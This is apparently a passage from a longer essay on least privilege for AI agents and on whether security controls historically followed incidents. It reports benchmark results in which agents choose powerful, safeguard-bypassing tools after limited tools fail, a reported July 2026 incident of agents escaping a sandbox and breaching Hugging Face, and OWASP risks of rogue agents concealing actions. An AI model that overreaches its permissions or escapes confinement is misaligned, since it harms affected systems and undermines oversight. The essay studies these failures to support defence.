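These figures describe what the servers' code can do, which includes access the servers need. A weather server has to use the network, and a server that runs tests has to start programs. Li and colleagues also examined the code without running it, so some of the functions they counted may never run in normal use. Their stronger evidence of unnecessary access comes from individual cases, such as a server for publishing blog posts that could start other programs and copy files without restriction.

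They also conclude that developer tools are the riskiest category, with 626 sensitive calls, and that unpopular servers make far more such calls than popular ones. Their table casts doubt on this. In the API development category, the counts for the four resources add up to 589, more than the stated total of 511. The totals for all categories add up to 2,617, close to the number of servers in the study. The totals therefore seem to count servers rather than calls, and developer tools may rank first only because the directory lists more of them.

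The study gives good reason to isolate MCP servers, since nothing confines the ones that request too much access. It can't show how common excess access is, because that would require comparing each server's access with the tasks its users give it.

### Which tools agents choose

Even when a user has authorised a powerful tool, the agent doesn't have to use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three limited tools and three powerful ones, and any one of the six can complete the task. In one, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The limited tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and records. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks.

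The first call to each limited tool fails with a temporary error, such as server maintenance, but a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count its behaviour as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three limited ones. Two language models and then two human reviewers checked that the limited tools were sufficient, since otherwise a powerful tool could have been the right choice.

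Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Tool failures caused much of it. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after one limited tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The models' choices also depended on the type of power a tool offered. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, chose tools that bypass a safeguard in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered them, but chose tools that affect more people or systems than necessary in only 13.1%.

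In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all the scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Their team includes the researchers who proposed elastic least privilege. The table shows percentages of scenarios for the seven models tested in both studies.

| Model | Powerful tool too early, Yang and colleagues | Powerful tool too early, rerun | Powerful tool at any point, rerun |
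|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 62.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 |

Some models' rates changed greatly in the rerun. Llama's fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, and it almost never moved to a powerful tool after a failure. The two studies ordered the tools and ran the models differently, so a model's exact rate depends as much on the test as on the model. Only three of the eight models in the rerun exceeded 30%, all of them versions of Qwen.

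The original measure also doesn't count agents that try each limited tool once and then use a powerful one, even though a second attempt with any limited tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but eventually used one in 87.3%. Switching late is easier to defend because an agent can't know that a second attempt will succeed, but it still gives the task more authority than it needs.

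Both measures come from unusually bad conditions, in which every limited tool fails at first. When Parkinson and colleagues also tested three small models without failures, the two Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios, so their high rates were mostly a reaction to errors. How often agents make this choice in real work depends on how often their tools fail, which neither study measured.

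Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop models from choosing powerful tools too early. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7, but it chose powerful tools too early in 60.7% of scenarios, up from 50.4%. The other model's rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

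### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

Elastic least privilege is based on the assumption that an agent might choose less access if it could see the cost. The rerun tested a simpler version without enforcing a budget. Parkinson and colleagues labeled each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared these labels, an instruction to use the fewest permissions and retry at the same level after a failure, and the two together. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that each model completed without using a powerful tool.

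| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

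Labels describing tools' access, used alone, reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but safe task completion improved little for most models. They usually tried more of the limited tools and then used a powerful one anyway. With labels, DeepSeek's use of powerful tools rose from 62.9% to 71.3% of scenarios, partly because it less often gave up without calling any tool. Labels with irrelevant information, such as a tool's response time, didn't reduce early use for any model, so the information about access had some effect.

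The instruction helped more, and five models did best with both. Part of that benefit may come from the test's design, because the instruction tells the agent to retry and in ToolPrivBench a retry always works. Claude scored low for a different reason, as it usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is cautious but leaves the task unfinished.

Labels and instructions are easy to add, but an agent can ignore both. Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios even when it had both. Removing powerful tools that a task doesn't need would prevent this entirely, so the larger question is why people leave them in place.

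### Coarse scopes and accounts built for people

Sometimes a service doesn't offer the narrow permission a task needs. Koishybayev and colleagues found that outside build services such as Travis CI and CircleCI asked Bitbucket and GitLab only for permission to read code. On GitHub, they had to request the "repo" scope, which gave full access to all the user's public and private repositories. The assistant in the GitHub case held a token with the same scope. GitHub's narrower tokens avoid this, but a developer has to choose one, and a program written for the older tokens may need changes.

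Older identity systems create a similar problem at a higher level. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues point out that agents reach files and services through access controls designed for people and ordinary programs. Companies change these controls slowly and review them periodically, if at all. That may work for an employee who does the same job for years, but an agent's job can change several times in an hour. An administrator can assign a role to the agent's account, but can't limit that role to the time the agent spends fixing a particular build.

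Companies that run agents under shared service accounts don't separate the agents' access. A shared account needs every permission that any of its agents requires, so each agent also gets permissions that only the others need.

### One grant for many tasks

Excess access grows with the variety of an agent's work. Suppose an agent handles n kinds of task, each of which needs k permissions, and m of those are common to every task. If no other permissions overlap, a fixed grant that covers all the work contains

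m + n(k − m)

permissions. With k = 5 and m = 2, an agent that does one kind of task needs five permissions. An agent that does ten kinds needs 2 + 10 × 3 = 32, and 27 of them are unnecessary during any one task. The developer hasn't made a mistake, because every permission in the grant is necessary for something.

When developers set up an agent, they often don't know which tasks it will be given. They must either guess and grant broad access, or let the agent sometimes stop to ask for permission, which leads to the approval fatigue described earlier.

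An agent's permissions also tend to grow over time. When a task fails because the agent lacks a permission, somebody adds it, and nothing prompts them to remove it when the task is done. Parkinson and colleagues warn that even owners who review each addition may approve a series of reasonable ones that together give the agent too much access. Their design doesn't fully avoid this, because it lets the owner expand the agent's permanent permissions when the same need recurs.

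### Developer time and unfinished work

Working out the right permissions takes time from skilled people, and the work keeps growing. Microsoft counted 51,000 permissions across its customers' clouds in 2023, 22% more than the year before. For each program, someone has to know what it does, find the matching permissions among thousands with similar names, and test the result. If they grant too little access, a part of the program that runs only once a month may fail.

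People can also disagree about how powerful a tool is. For the rerun of ToolPrivBench, a language model labelled 3,264 tools as read, write or administer. An independent person labelled a sample of 150 tools and agreed with 82% of the final labels. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model's label was "write" and the person's was "administer". If a company required approval only for "administer" tools, an agent could use those 20 tools without approval under the model's labels, but not under the person's.

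Restrictions can also stop an agent from finishing its work. This happened in tests of FIDES and CaMeL, two systems that keep untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. A coding agent has to read error messages and source code to decide what to do next, so a planner that couldn't read them would often be stuck. This may help explain why two major coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, let the model that chooses the actions read the results of tool calls. Both rely mainly on sandboxes, permission rules and reviewers to limit what an agent can do after it has read a malicious file.

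### Local agents and untested sandboxes

A security team may set an agent's permissions in a company, but on a personal computer this falls to the user, who often has no security training. Installing an MCP server can be as simple as adding an entry to a settings file, and Li and colleagues note that the server then inherits broad access to the computer. Limiting that access takes extra steps, such as creating a container and deciding which folders to share. The agent still works if the user skips these steps, and it often works better because nothing gets blocked.

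A better default could help these users more than advice would, since very few GitHub developers changed the default they were given. A sandbox that starts automatically and limits the agent to the project's folder would protect even users who have never heard of least privilege. It would have to cover MCP servers as well as shell commands, and users would need an easy way to share another folder without turning off the sandbox.

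Buyers also lack an accepted test for comparing sandboxes. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy is one attempt at a common scale, but few of its scores come from tests. Buyers can easily see which agent finishes more tasks, but not which sandbox is harder to escape. A company that spends money on a stronger sandbox may therefore gain few customers, especially if the sandbox makes the product slower or harder to install.

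### Costs that fall on other people

The person who sets an agent's permissions doesn't always pay when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer could spend $200 of time narrowing an agent's access to prevent a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected saving is $1,000 a year, so the work is worthwhile. But if customers would bear nine-tenths of the loss, the developer's expected saving is only $100 a year, and leaving the access broad is cheaper. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever one party sets the permissions and another suffers most of the harm.

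In software development, a repository's owner saves a few minutes by keeping the default permissions, while the people who download the code face much of the risk. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 97% of the repositories they studied ran at least one add-on from a creator GitHub had not verified. If one of these add-ons is malicious and the workflow running it can write to the repository, the add-on can change code that thousands of other people download.

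A company can reduce this mismatch internally by charging the cost of an incident to the team that set the permissions. Customers and others outside the company would still need a contract or a law that makes it pay for their losses.

### When broad access is reasonable

By the same arithmetic, broad access can be the better choice. If the worst likely loss is $5,000 instead of $100,000, a 1% annual chance of it costs $50 a year on average, so spending $200 to prevent it makes little sense for an agent that will run for only a year. Narrow permissions can also interrupt tasks and take up somebody's time whenever a needed permission is missing. For a student's practice project or a prototype that will soon be deleted, those interruptions may do more harm than the excess access.

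This argument is most convincing when the agent can reach nothing valuable. An agent that works on a copy of public code, in a sandbox without credentials or network access, can safely have permission to change every file in that copy. The developer doesn't need to predict which files the task involves, because a mistake can damage only the copy. Isolation can then replace much of the work of choosing fine-grained permissions.

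Being able to undo an agent's actions is a weaker reason for broad access than it may seem. A developer can recover deleted code from an earlier version but can't make a leaked file private again, so even an agent with read-only access can cause permanent harm. A company that allows broad access for work it considers reversible should check what the agent can read and where it can send data, as well as what it can change.

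Low-stakes projects can also become important without anyone reconsidering their permissions. A prototype may gain real customers, or a developer may give a test agent a working password to solve a problem quickly. Expiry dates on broad permissions would help, because somebody would have to renew them and could check whether the original reasons still apply.

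## Have software security controls usually followed incidents?

A developer who leaves broad access in place may narrow it only after something goes wrong. Computer security has many stories in which a new control soon follows a worm or a theft. Three dates help to test these stories: when the idea was published, when the incident happened, and when the control became common or the default. An incident can't have inspired an idea that was already in print, but it may have persuaded people to use it.

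| Incident and control | Idea published | Incident | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm; an emergency response team | November 1988, after the worm | November 1988 | December 1988 |
| Windows worms; a firewall that is on by default | 1975 | July 2001 to August 2003 | August 2004 |
| Operation Aurora; checks on every request inside Google's network | 2004 | Late 2009 | About 2014 at Google, later elsewhere |
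| Capital One breach; a safer way to fetch credentials in Amazon's cloud | 1988 | March 2019 | Optional from November 2019, standard on new server types from 2024 |
| SolarWinds; zero-trust plans for US agencies | 2010, with a federal guide in August 2020 | Discovered in December 2020 | Deadline of September 2024 |

The dates in the first column depend on how general an idea one accepts. For the Windows firewall, the date is 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder described fail-safe defaults, long before anyone sold a firewall for a home computer. For Capital One, it is 1988, when Hardy described the confused deputy. The order of the dates also does not show that an incident caused a change. Showing that requires a participant's account or a document that connects the two.

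### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988, a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet and reached about 6,000 computers. Bill Scherlis worked at DARPA, the US defence research agency behind the network. He told Claims Journal (2015) that he and a colleague spent 72 hours coordinating the people at two universities who were trying to identify and stop the worm. Neither wanted to improvise like that again, so Scherlis wrote a memo recommending a permanent team. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December.

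The evidence that the worm led to CERT's creation is very strong. In its press release, DARPA (1988) gave the recent worm as an example of the threats CERT would handle, and the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* describes CERT as an outgrowth of the incident.

But CERT did not limit what a program could reach. Its staff put experts in touch with affected users and helped to find and repair flaws, but opening it did not immediately make any computer harder to attack. CERT was set up quickly, probably because DARPA could create an office and a list of contacts without asking anyone to change their software.

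### Windows worms and the firewall

Microsoft learned of the Code Red worm in July 2001, and within two weeks the worm had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. In a memo to all employees on 15 January 2002, Bill Gates made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority and told them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The full text, in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), mentions the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and several highly publicised viruses as reminders of why security mattered. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) leaves out the terrorist attacks and attributes the memo to Code Red, Nimda and an earlier virus, "I Love You".

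People who were there remember a less direct path. Michael Howard, a security engineer, recalled in a Microsoft anniversary post that in 2001 his team was already helping product groups write safer code and he was writing a book about it. The worms made some customers reconsider using Microsoft's web server, and Howard sensed a change in the company. In October, the team behind .NET, a set of programming tools, showed him security flaws found in its own product, then stopped development to train its engineers and search for more. Howard presented his work to Gates in December, when another executive was already planning a wider initiative.

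Steve Lipner, who managed the response to both worms, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that managers met later in 2001 to work out how to fix the problem, and decided that Windows Server 2003 might benefit from the same kind of pause. The worms therefore gave Microsoft a reason to act across the company, using a method that came from a team that had searched for its own mistakes.

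Windows XP went on sale in 2001 with a firewall that could block unwanted connections, but Microsoft left it off by default. Few users noticed it, and those who turned it on could no longer share a printer over a network unless they knew how to open specific ports, as eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* explains. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Three days after the worm appeared, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) reported that Microsoft would ship new copies of XP with the firewall on. Lipner defended the original setting as probably right for its time. Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of the company, said Microsoft had never before changed the defaults of a product already on sale.

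Existing users had to wait for Service Pack 2, a free update. Todd Wanke, who managed it, said in an interview in *Programming Windows* that the first plan was just to turn on the firewall and ship the update. He expected this to take three months, but it took more than a year, and the plan began to change once his team tested existing programs with the firewall on. Sasser, another worm that the firewall could have blocked, spread in the meantime. Microsoft released the update in August 2004, and *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (Manion and McDowell, 2004) was published as official US guidance by the end of that month.

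Wanke named the Slammer and Blaster worms as the background to the project, but he dated an early planning conversation to June or July 2003, before Blaster. Either he misremembered the month, or Slammer, from January 2003, started the plan and Blaster made it urgent. Even a direct participant's account, given little more than a year later, is imperfect evidence of which incident mattered.

The new default seems to have helped. Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* reports Microsoft's claim that people with the update were 13 to 15 times less likely to be infected by some of the most common malicious software. But this is the company's own comparison, people who install updates may be more careful in other ways, and the update changed much more than the firewall.

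### Operation Aurora and BeyondCorp

Most companies once trusted any computer inside the office network and concentrated on keeping outsiders out. In 2004, a group of corporate security managers called the Jericho Forum began arguing that the boundary around the network was disappearing and that companies should protect each system separately. This approach is now called "zero trust", a term that Expert Insights' *How Google Cloud Is Helping Organizations To Embrace Zero Trust* credits to John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, in 2010.

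In January 2010, Google disclosed that intruders had stolen its intellectual property. The attackers had targeted at least 20 organisations, according to *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019), and the campaign became known as Operation Aurora. Google then built BeyondCorp, which checks the user and the device instead of trusting a request because it comes from inside the network. This is close to what complete mediation requires.

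Google writes in *In Madrid, a pitch for “open security”* that Aurora "spurred" it to abandon the old model, and Walker (2022), its president of global affairs, presents the attack as a story of how Google got security wrong. Both accounts came more than a decade after the attack, from a company that now sells a product called BeyondCorp Enterprise, so they deserve some caution. They are still better evidence of the cause than the dates alone, since Google was in a position to know why it spent the money.

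The work was slow. Google published its first BeyondCorp paper about five years after the attack. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) observed that many organisations were still trying to adopt similar models. Andy Ellis, then head of security at the internet company Akamai, wrote that his company had taken nine years to work out what it wanted and build it (article republished in Berkman Klein Center, *9 Years After*, 2019).

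### Capital One and SolarWinds

Programs on a server rented from Amazon's cloud can fetch temporary credentials from the metadata service, which has an internal address. In March 2019, an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall at Capital One, a US bank, to obtain the credentials of the server it ran on. Those credentials gave access to data about roughly 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The firewall was a confused deputy, because it was allowed to contact the metadata service but did so for an outsider. Amazon told a US senator that Capital One had probably also given the firewall broader permissions than the bank intended, so least privilege would have reduced the loss.

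In November 2019, four months after the bank disclosed the breach, Amazon introduced a second version of the service. It requires a program to obtain a session token before requesting credentials, which is hard to do through a misdirected intermediary. Amazon described the new version as an extra layer of protection against several common mistakes and did not present it as a response to Capital One, though the timing suggests a connection. The old version kept working unless a customer turned it off, and Amazon did not make the new one standard for newly released server types until 2024.

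The link between SolarWinds and US policy is better documented. In December 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which government agencies and companies had installed. Zero trust could have limited what the infected software reached, though it would not have kept the code out. In May 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust, and the White House named SolarWinds in its explanation of the order. In January 2022, the president's budget office set targets for agencies to meet by September 2024.

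But NIST had published its guide to zero-trust architecture in August 2020, four months before anyone discovered the intrusion. The incident helped turn the government's existing advice into an instruction. The White House also named the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, which took place only five days before Biden signed the order. That attack can hardly have shaped much of the plan, which shows how easily officials can attach a recent incident to work they have nearly finished.

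### Controls that came before a known incident

Computer scientists anticipated the general problem before the internet existed. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, published 21 years before the Morris worm, Ware (1967) listed the ways information could leak when many people used one computer remotely. These included failures of the hardware that separates programs, careless or dishonest operators, and users who alter the system's software to give themselves access. Ware did not debate whether such espionage was already happening, but assumed the problem existed "at least in principle if not in fact".

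Some designers acted on this kind of warning. ADEPT-50, a shared computer system of the late 1960s, had built-in security controls, and Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* cites Ware in explaining them. Ware had pointed out that such military systems had an advantage, because federal rules already specified how to protect classified information, whether or not anyone had stolen any. No such rules covered most private data, so he expected its owners to pay only for protection against threats they could see.

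OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, is a more mixed example. Its developers split it so that a small part kept administrator rights while the part that handled messages from strangers had almost none. They made this "privilege separation" the default in June 2002, days before they disclosed a serious flaw whose damage it limited. Users who had it were protected from break-ins through that flaw. However, attackers had exploited an earlier OpenSSH flaw in 2001, so the developers already had evidence of real attacks.

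Google's Chrome browser had a sandbox when it launched in September 2008, and its designers had studied the flaws that other browsers had suffered. The same year, Apple opened its App Store and the first Android phone went on sale. Worms had already spread between older phones, and both new systems confined each app from the start. These companies learned from other companies' incidents before they had any of their own.

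A control can be developed before an incident but become the default only after it, as happened with site isolation in Chrome. Site isolation runs websites in separate processes to stop one site's code from reading another's data. Chrome's engineers had worked on it for years and offered it as an option in December 2017. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of processor flaws that could let a program read memory it should not. Spectre was a research discovery rather than an attack on users. Google made site isolation the default on desktop computers that summer, citing Spectre, although it increased the browser's memory use by roughly a tenth.

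Most of these early controls arrived with a new product. Chrome, the phone systems and ADEPT-50 had no existing users whose programs might stop working. Windows XP's firewall and Amazon's metadata service did have such users, and their makers changed the default only after an incident. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* notes that people often ignored security features out of fear that "something might break". An incident may matter most when a control would disrupt something people already use, because the incident gives the maker an excuse for the disruption. OpenSSH also fits this explanation, since users could barely tell that the program had been split. About ten cases can suggest this pattern but are too few to establish it.

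### Missing stories and coincidences

Cases like these are a poor sample for estimating how often controls follow incidents. When a control prevents an attack, the attempt may go unnoticed, and it is rarely reported even if someone notices it.

Suppose developers adopt 60 controls before any incident and 40 after one. If people write about all 40 that followed an incident but only 6 of the other 60, a reader will find 46 accounts, and 87% of them will begin with an incident, although the true share is 40%. These numbers are invented, but published accounts will overstate the share whenever people are more likely to write about a control that followed an incident.

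Coincidence makes it worse, because incidents are common. If four notable incidents happen each year at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the six months before any particular date is

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86.

About 86% of new controls would then follow a recent incident even if incidents had no influence, so Amazon's timing is weaker evidence than Scherlis's memo.

A list of famous incidents, each paired with one control, also leaves out the incidents that changed nothing, so it can't show how often an incident leads to any improvement. A fairer study would start with a complete set, such as every security default that one operating system changed over 20 years, and look in the developers' records for the reason behind each change.

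In four of the five pairs in the table, people had published the main idea before the incident. The delay in those cases came from persuading somebody to adopt it, and often also from the years of work then needed to make it the default.

### When reacting can work as well as planning

Waiting for attacks could still be a sensible policy, because a company usually has more weaknesses than it can afford to repair, and attacks reveal which ones matter. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives conditions under which a defender who only reacts does almost as well as one who planned perfectly.

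The model represents a system as a graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take between states. The defender has a budget B to divide among the edges. If the defender spends d(e) on edge e, the attacker pays d(e)/w(e) to use it, where w(e) measures how hard the edge is to defend. The attacker collects a reward for each state reached, and profit is the total reward minus the total cost.

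The game runs for many rounds. In each, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which path. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the graph and spends nothing on an edge until an attacker has used it.

After each attack, the defender updates the division. Let N(e) be the number of attacks so far that have used edge e, and let β be a number between 0 and 1. The edge's share of the budget in the next round is proportional to

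β^(−N(e)/w(e)).

Suppose a company knows of two routes into its database, both with w = 1, and sets β at 0.8. Attackers have used the website three times and staff laptops once. The weights are 0.8⁻³ ≈ 1.95 and 0.8⁻¹ = 1.25, so the website gets 61% of the budget and the laptops 39%. If β were close to 0, almost the whole budget would go to the website and the laptops would be left open, whereas a β close to 1 would keep the split nearly even. In the version that Barth and colleagues analyse, β rises towards 1 as attacks accumulate, so the defender reacts strongly at first and less strongly later.

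They then compare this defender with one who knew the whole system from the start but had to choose a single division of the budget and keep it. The reactive defender's regret is the extra profit per attack that the attacker makes because of the defender's ignorance. After T attacks on a graph with E edges, the regret is at most

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + m)/T,

where m is the average of 1/w(e). Both terms shrink towards zero as T grows, whatever the attacker does.

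With 20 edges and every w equal to 1, the limit falls from about 0.79B after 10 attacks to 0.16B after 100 and 0.013B after 10,000. After ten attacks, the theorem still allows the attacker an extra profit worth most of the security budget on every attack. The bound covers the worst case, so a real defender may learn faster, but it gives little assurance to a company that expects only a few attacks.

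Reacting can do better than planning when the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose ten targets look alike but only one holds anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly, so the valuable target gets a tenth of it. The attacker's return per unit of cost is ten times what it would be against a planner who knew. A reactive defender learns which target is valuable by watching where the attacks go.

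### What the theorem assumes

Barth and colleagues' result depends on attacks being repeated. They assume that the defender learns the attacker's path after every round and can move money from one defence to another without loss. They also assume that no single attack is catastrophic, and they acknowledge that reacting works poorly against catastrophic attacks because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned.

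The Windows worms met some of these conditions, since they were conspicuous, they recurred, and Microsoft survived them all. But Microsoft could not change its defences freely. A change of default that Wanke expected to finish in three months took more than a year. The SolarWinds attack did not meet the condition of visibility. The intruders were inside their victims' networks for months before anyone noticed, and defenders can't learn from an attack that nobody has seen. Google survived Aurora, but no later control could recover the stolen information.

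The theorem also assumes a reactive defender who examines every attack and adjusts at once, so it does not justify a company leaving a known weakness alone through several incidents. Barth and colleagues advise companies to invest in monitoring and to become quicker at changing their defences. They warn against overreacting to the latest attack, and suggest counting all past attacks while giving older ones less weight.

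### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) start from a different problem: defenders don't know which attack is cheapest. In their model, the defender faces several threats and can buy a defence against each. The attacker knows the true cost of every attack, but the defender can only estimate it. The attacker chooses the cheapest attack still open and carries it out only if it is profitable. Once an attack reveals the weakest link, the defender can fix it, and the attacker moves to the next.

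Bank cards in the UK followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved faster than the banks had forecast to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and to purchases that didn't require presenting a card. Many banks then gave customers devices that checked PINs for online transactions.

In the main example, an asset worth $1 million earns 5% a year, and each successful attack loses the defender $25,000. There are 25 threats. The cheapest attack is expected to cost $15,000 to carry out, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. The table compares the return on security spending for a defender who must buy everything at the start with the return for one who can add defences later.

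| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | Return | Can add later: defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, waiting has no value. The defender blocks the 11 cheapest attacks, and the twelfth would cost $26,000, more than the $25,000 at stake. At an uncertainty of 1, the defender who can wait buys three fewer defences and is attacked in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%. But the return rises from 31.2% to 52.8%, because less money goes on defences that nobody would have attacked. At high uncertainty, protection is still worth buying for a defender who can react, but not for one with only one chance to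 buy it.

So a company may suffer breaches it could have prevented and still have spent its money well. Böhme and Moore see this as an addition to the usual explanation, that companies underinvest because other people bear the losses. They add two qualifications. If defences need a large investment that the company can't recover, it should buy more of them in advance when uncertainty is moderate. The model also counts only the defender's costs, so waiting to see which attack works may be good for a bank but bad for its customers, and governments may need to correct that.

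When the defender can add more defences later, the best plan in the table always starts with some in place. It starts with three at the highest uncertainty and nine at moderate uncertainty. A defender can also reduce uncertainty without being attacked. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to work done before a product's release, such as looking for flaws in the design. In the model, this work helps the defender learn where the weak links are and makes attacks more expensive, and it can lower total spending on security.

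Böhme and Moore's model fits least privilege poorly because it matches each defence with one threat, while a narrow credential reduces the loss however the attacker got in. In the graph used by Barth and colleagues, narrowing a credential resembles spending on an edge that is next to the valuable data and shared by many paths. Such a defence requires less knowledge of the attacker's plans, so uncertainty about the next attack is a weaker reason to delay it.

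### Evidence from US hospitals

Models can show that waiting to invest in security might pay, but not whether real organisations wait for good reasons. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson tested this with data on 2,386 US healthcare organisations. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, the data cover 2005 to 2009, and the central distinction is between proactive investments, made before a breach, and reactive ones, made in response to a breach.

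Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model, a statistical method that medical researchers often use to study survival. It estimates how each factor changes the rate at which organisations suffer a failure:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(bx).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline failure rate at time t, x is a factor such as the amount of proactive investment, and b is its estimated effect. If b were −0.2, one more unit of investment would multiply the failure rate by e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, a fall of 18%.

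They found that proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones. After accounting for the costs of security programmes and disclosing breaches, they concluded that proactive spending was also more cost-effective. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson urges hospitals to learn from their mistakes but "stop chasing the past".

Hospitals were not randomly assigned to invest early or late, and the resulting bias is hard to remove, so the study shows an association and probably overstates how much timing alone matters. A hospital can make a reactive investment only after a breach, so the reactive group contains more hospitals that were easy to attack or badly run to begin with. These hospitals might have suffered more breaches whenever they invested. Well-managed hospitals may also both invest early and avoid mistakes for other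 reasons. Reported breaches are an imperfect measure too, since a hospital with better monitoring will discover more of them.

Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investments helped less when outside pressure, such as regulation, had prompted them. One explanation is that a hospital can buy a system to satisfy a requirement and then hardly use it. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who also studied US hospitals, call this symbolic adoption. They distinguish it from substantive adoption, in which security becomes part of how people work, and argue that the difference affects how much an organisation benefits. Early spending therefore can't be judged by its date alone. If a hospital narrows its staff's access to patient records but lets everyone share an administrator's password, its adoption of least privilege is only symbolic, even if it came before any breach.

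These findings are compatible with Böhme and Moore's model, in which a defender who has a fair idea of the threats buys most defences in advance. Healthcare also departs from the model's assumptions in a way that favours acting early, because patients bear much of the harm when their records leak, and a hospital can't make those records private again by fixing the weakness afterwards.

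## Are controls for AI agents following incidents too?

Most of the advice on controls for AI agents predates the worst incident, but much of the enforcement followed it. By July 2026, security groups, companies and governments had recommended narrow permissions and firm separation between systems. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already used some of the recommended controls and added others afterwards.

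### Advice published before the breach

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of the ten main risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The list appeared in December 2025, seven months before the breach. One risk is that an agent uses leaked credentials or excess privileges to act beyond its intended scope. Others include the misuse of legitimate tools, forged messages between agents, and "rogue" agents that take actions of their own and conceal them.

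The list was partly a reaction to events. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present it as a response to what incidents had revealed, and they name an example for six of the ten risks. One example, the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs staged in May 2025, was a demonstration that harmed nobody. OWASP had already published a catalogue of threats to agents, with ways to reduce them, in February 2025, so some of its advice came before the examples.

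Companies gave more specific instructions. Meta published its Rule of Two in 2025, and in January 2026 NVIDIA listed blocking network access to all but known destinations as a mandatory control for coding agents.

Governments followed on 1 May 2026, when six agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. They warn that attackers can steal keys that several agents share, and that poor separation lets a break-in spread from one agent's environment to the next.

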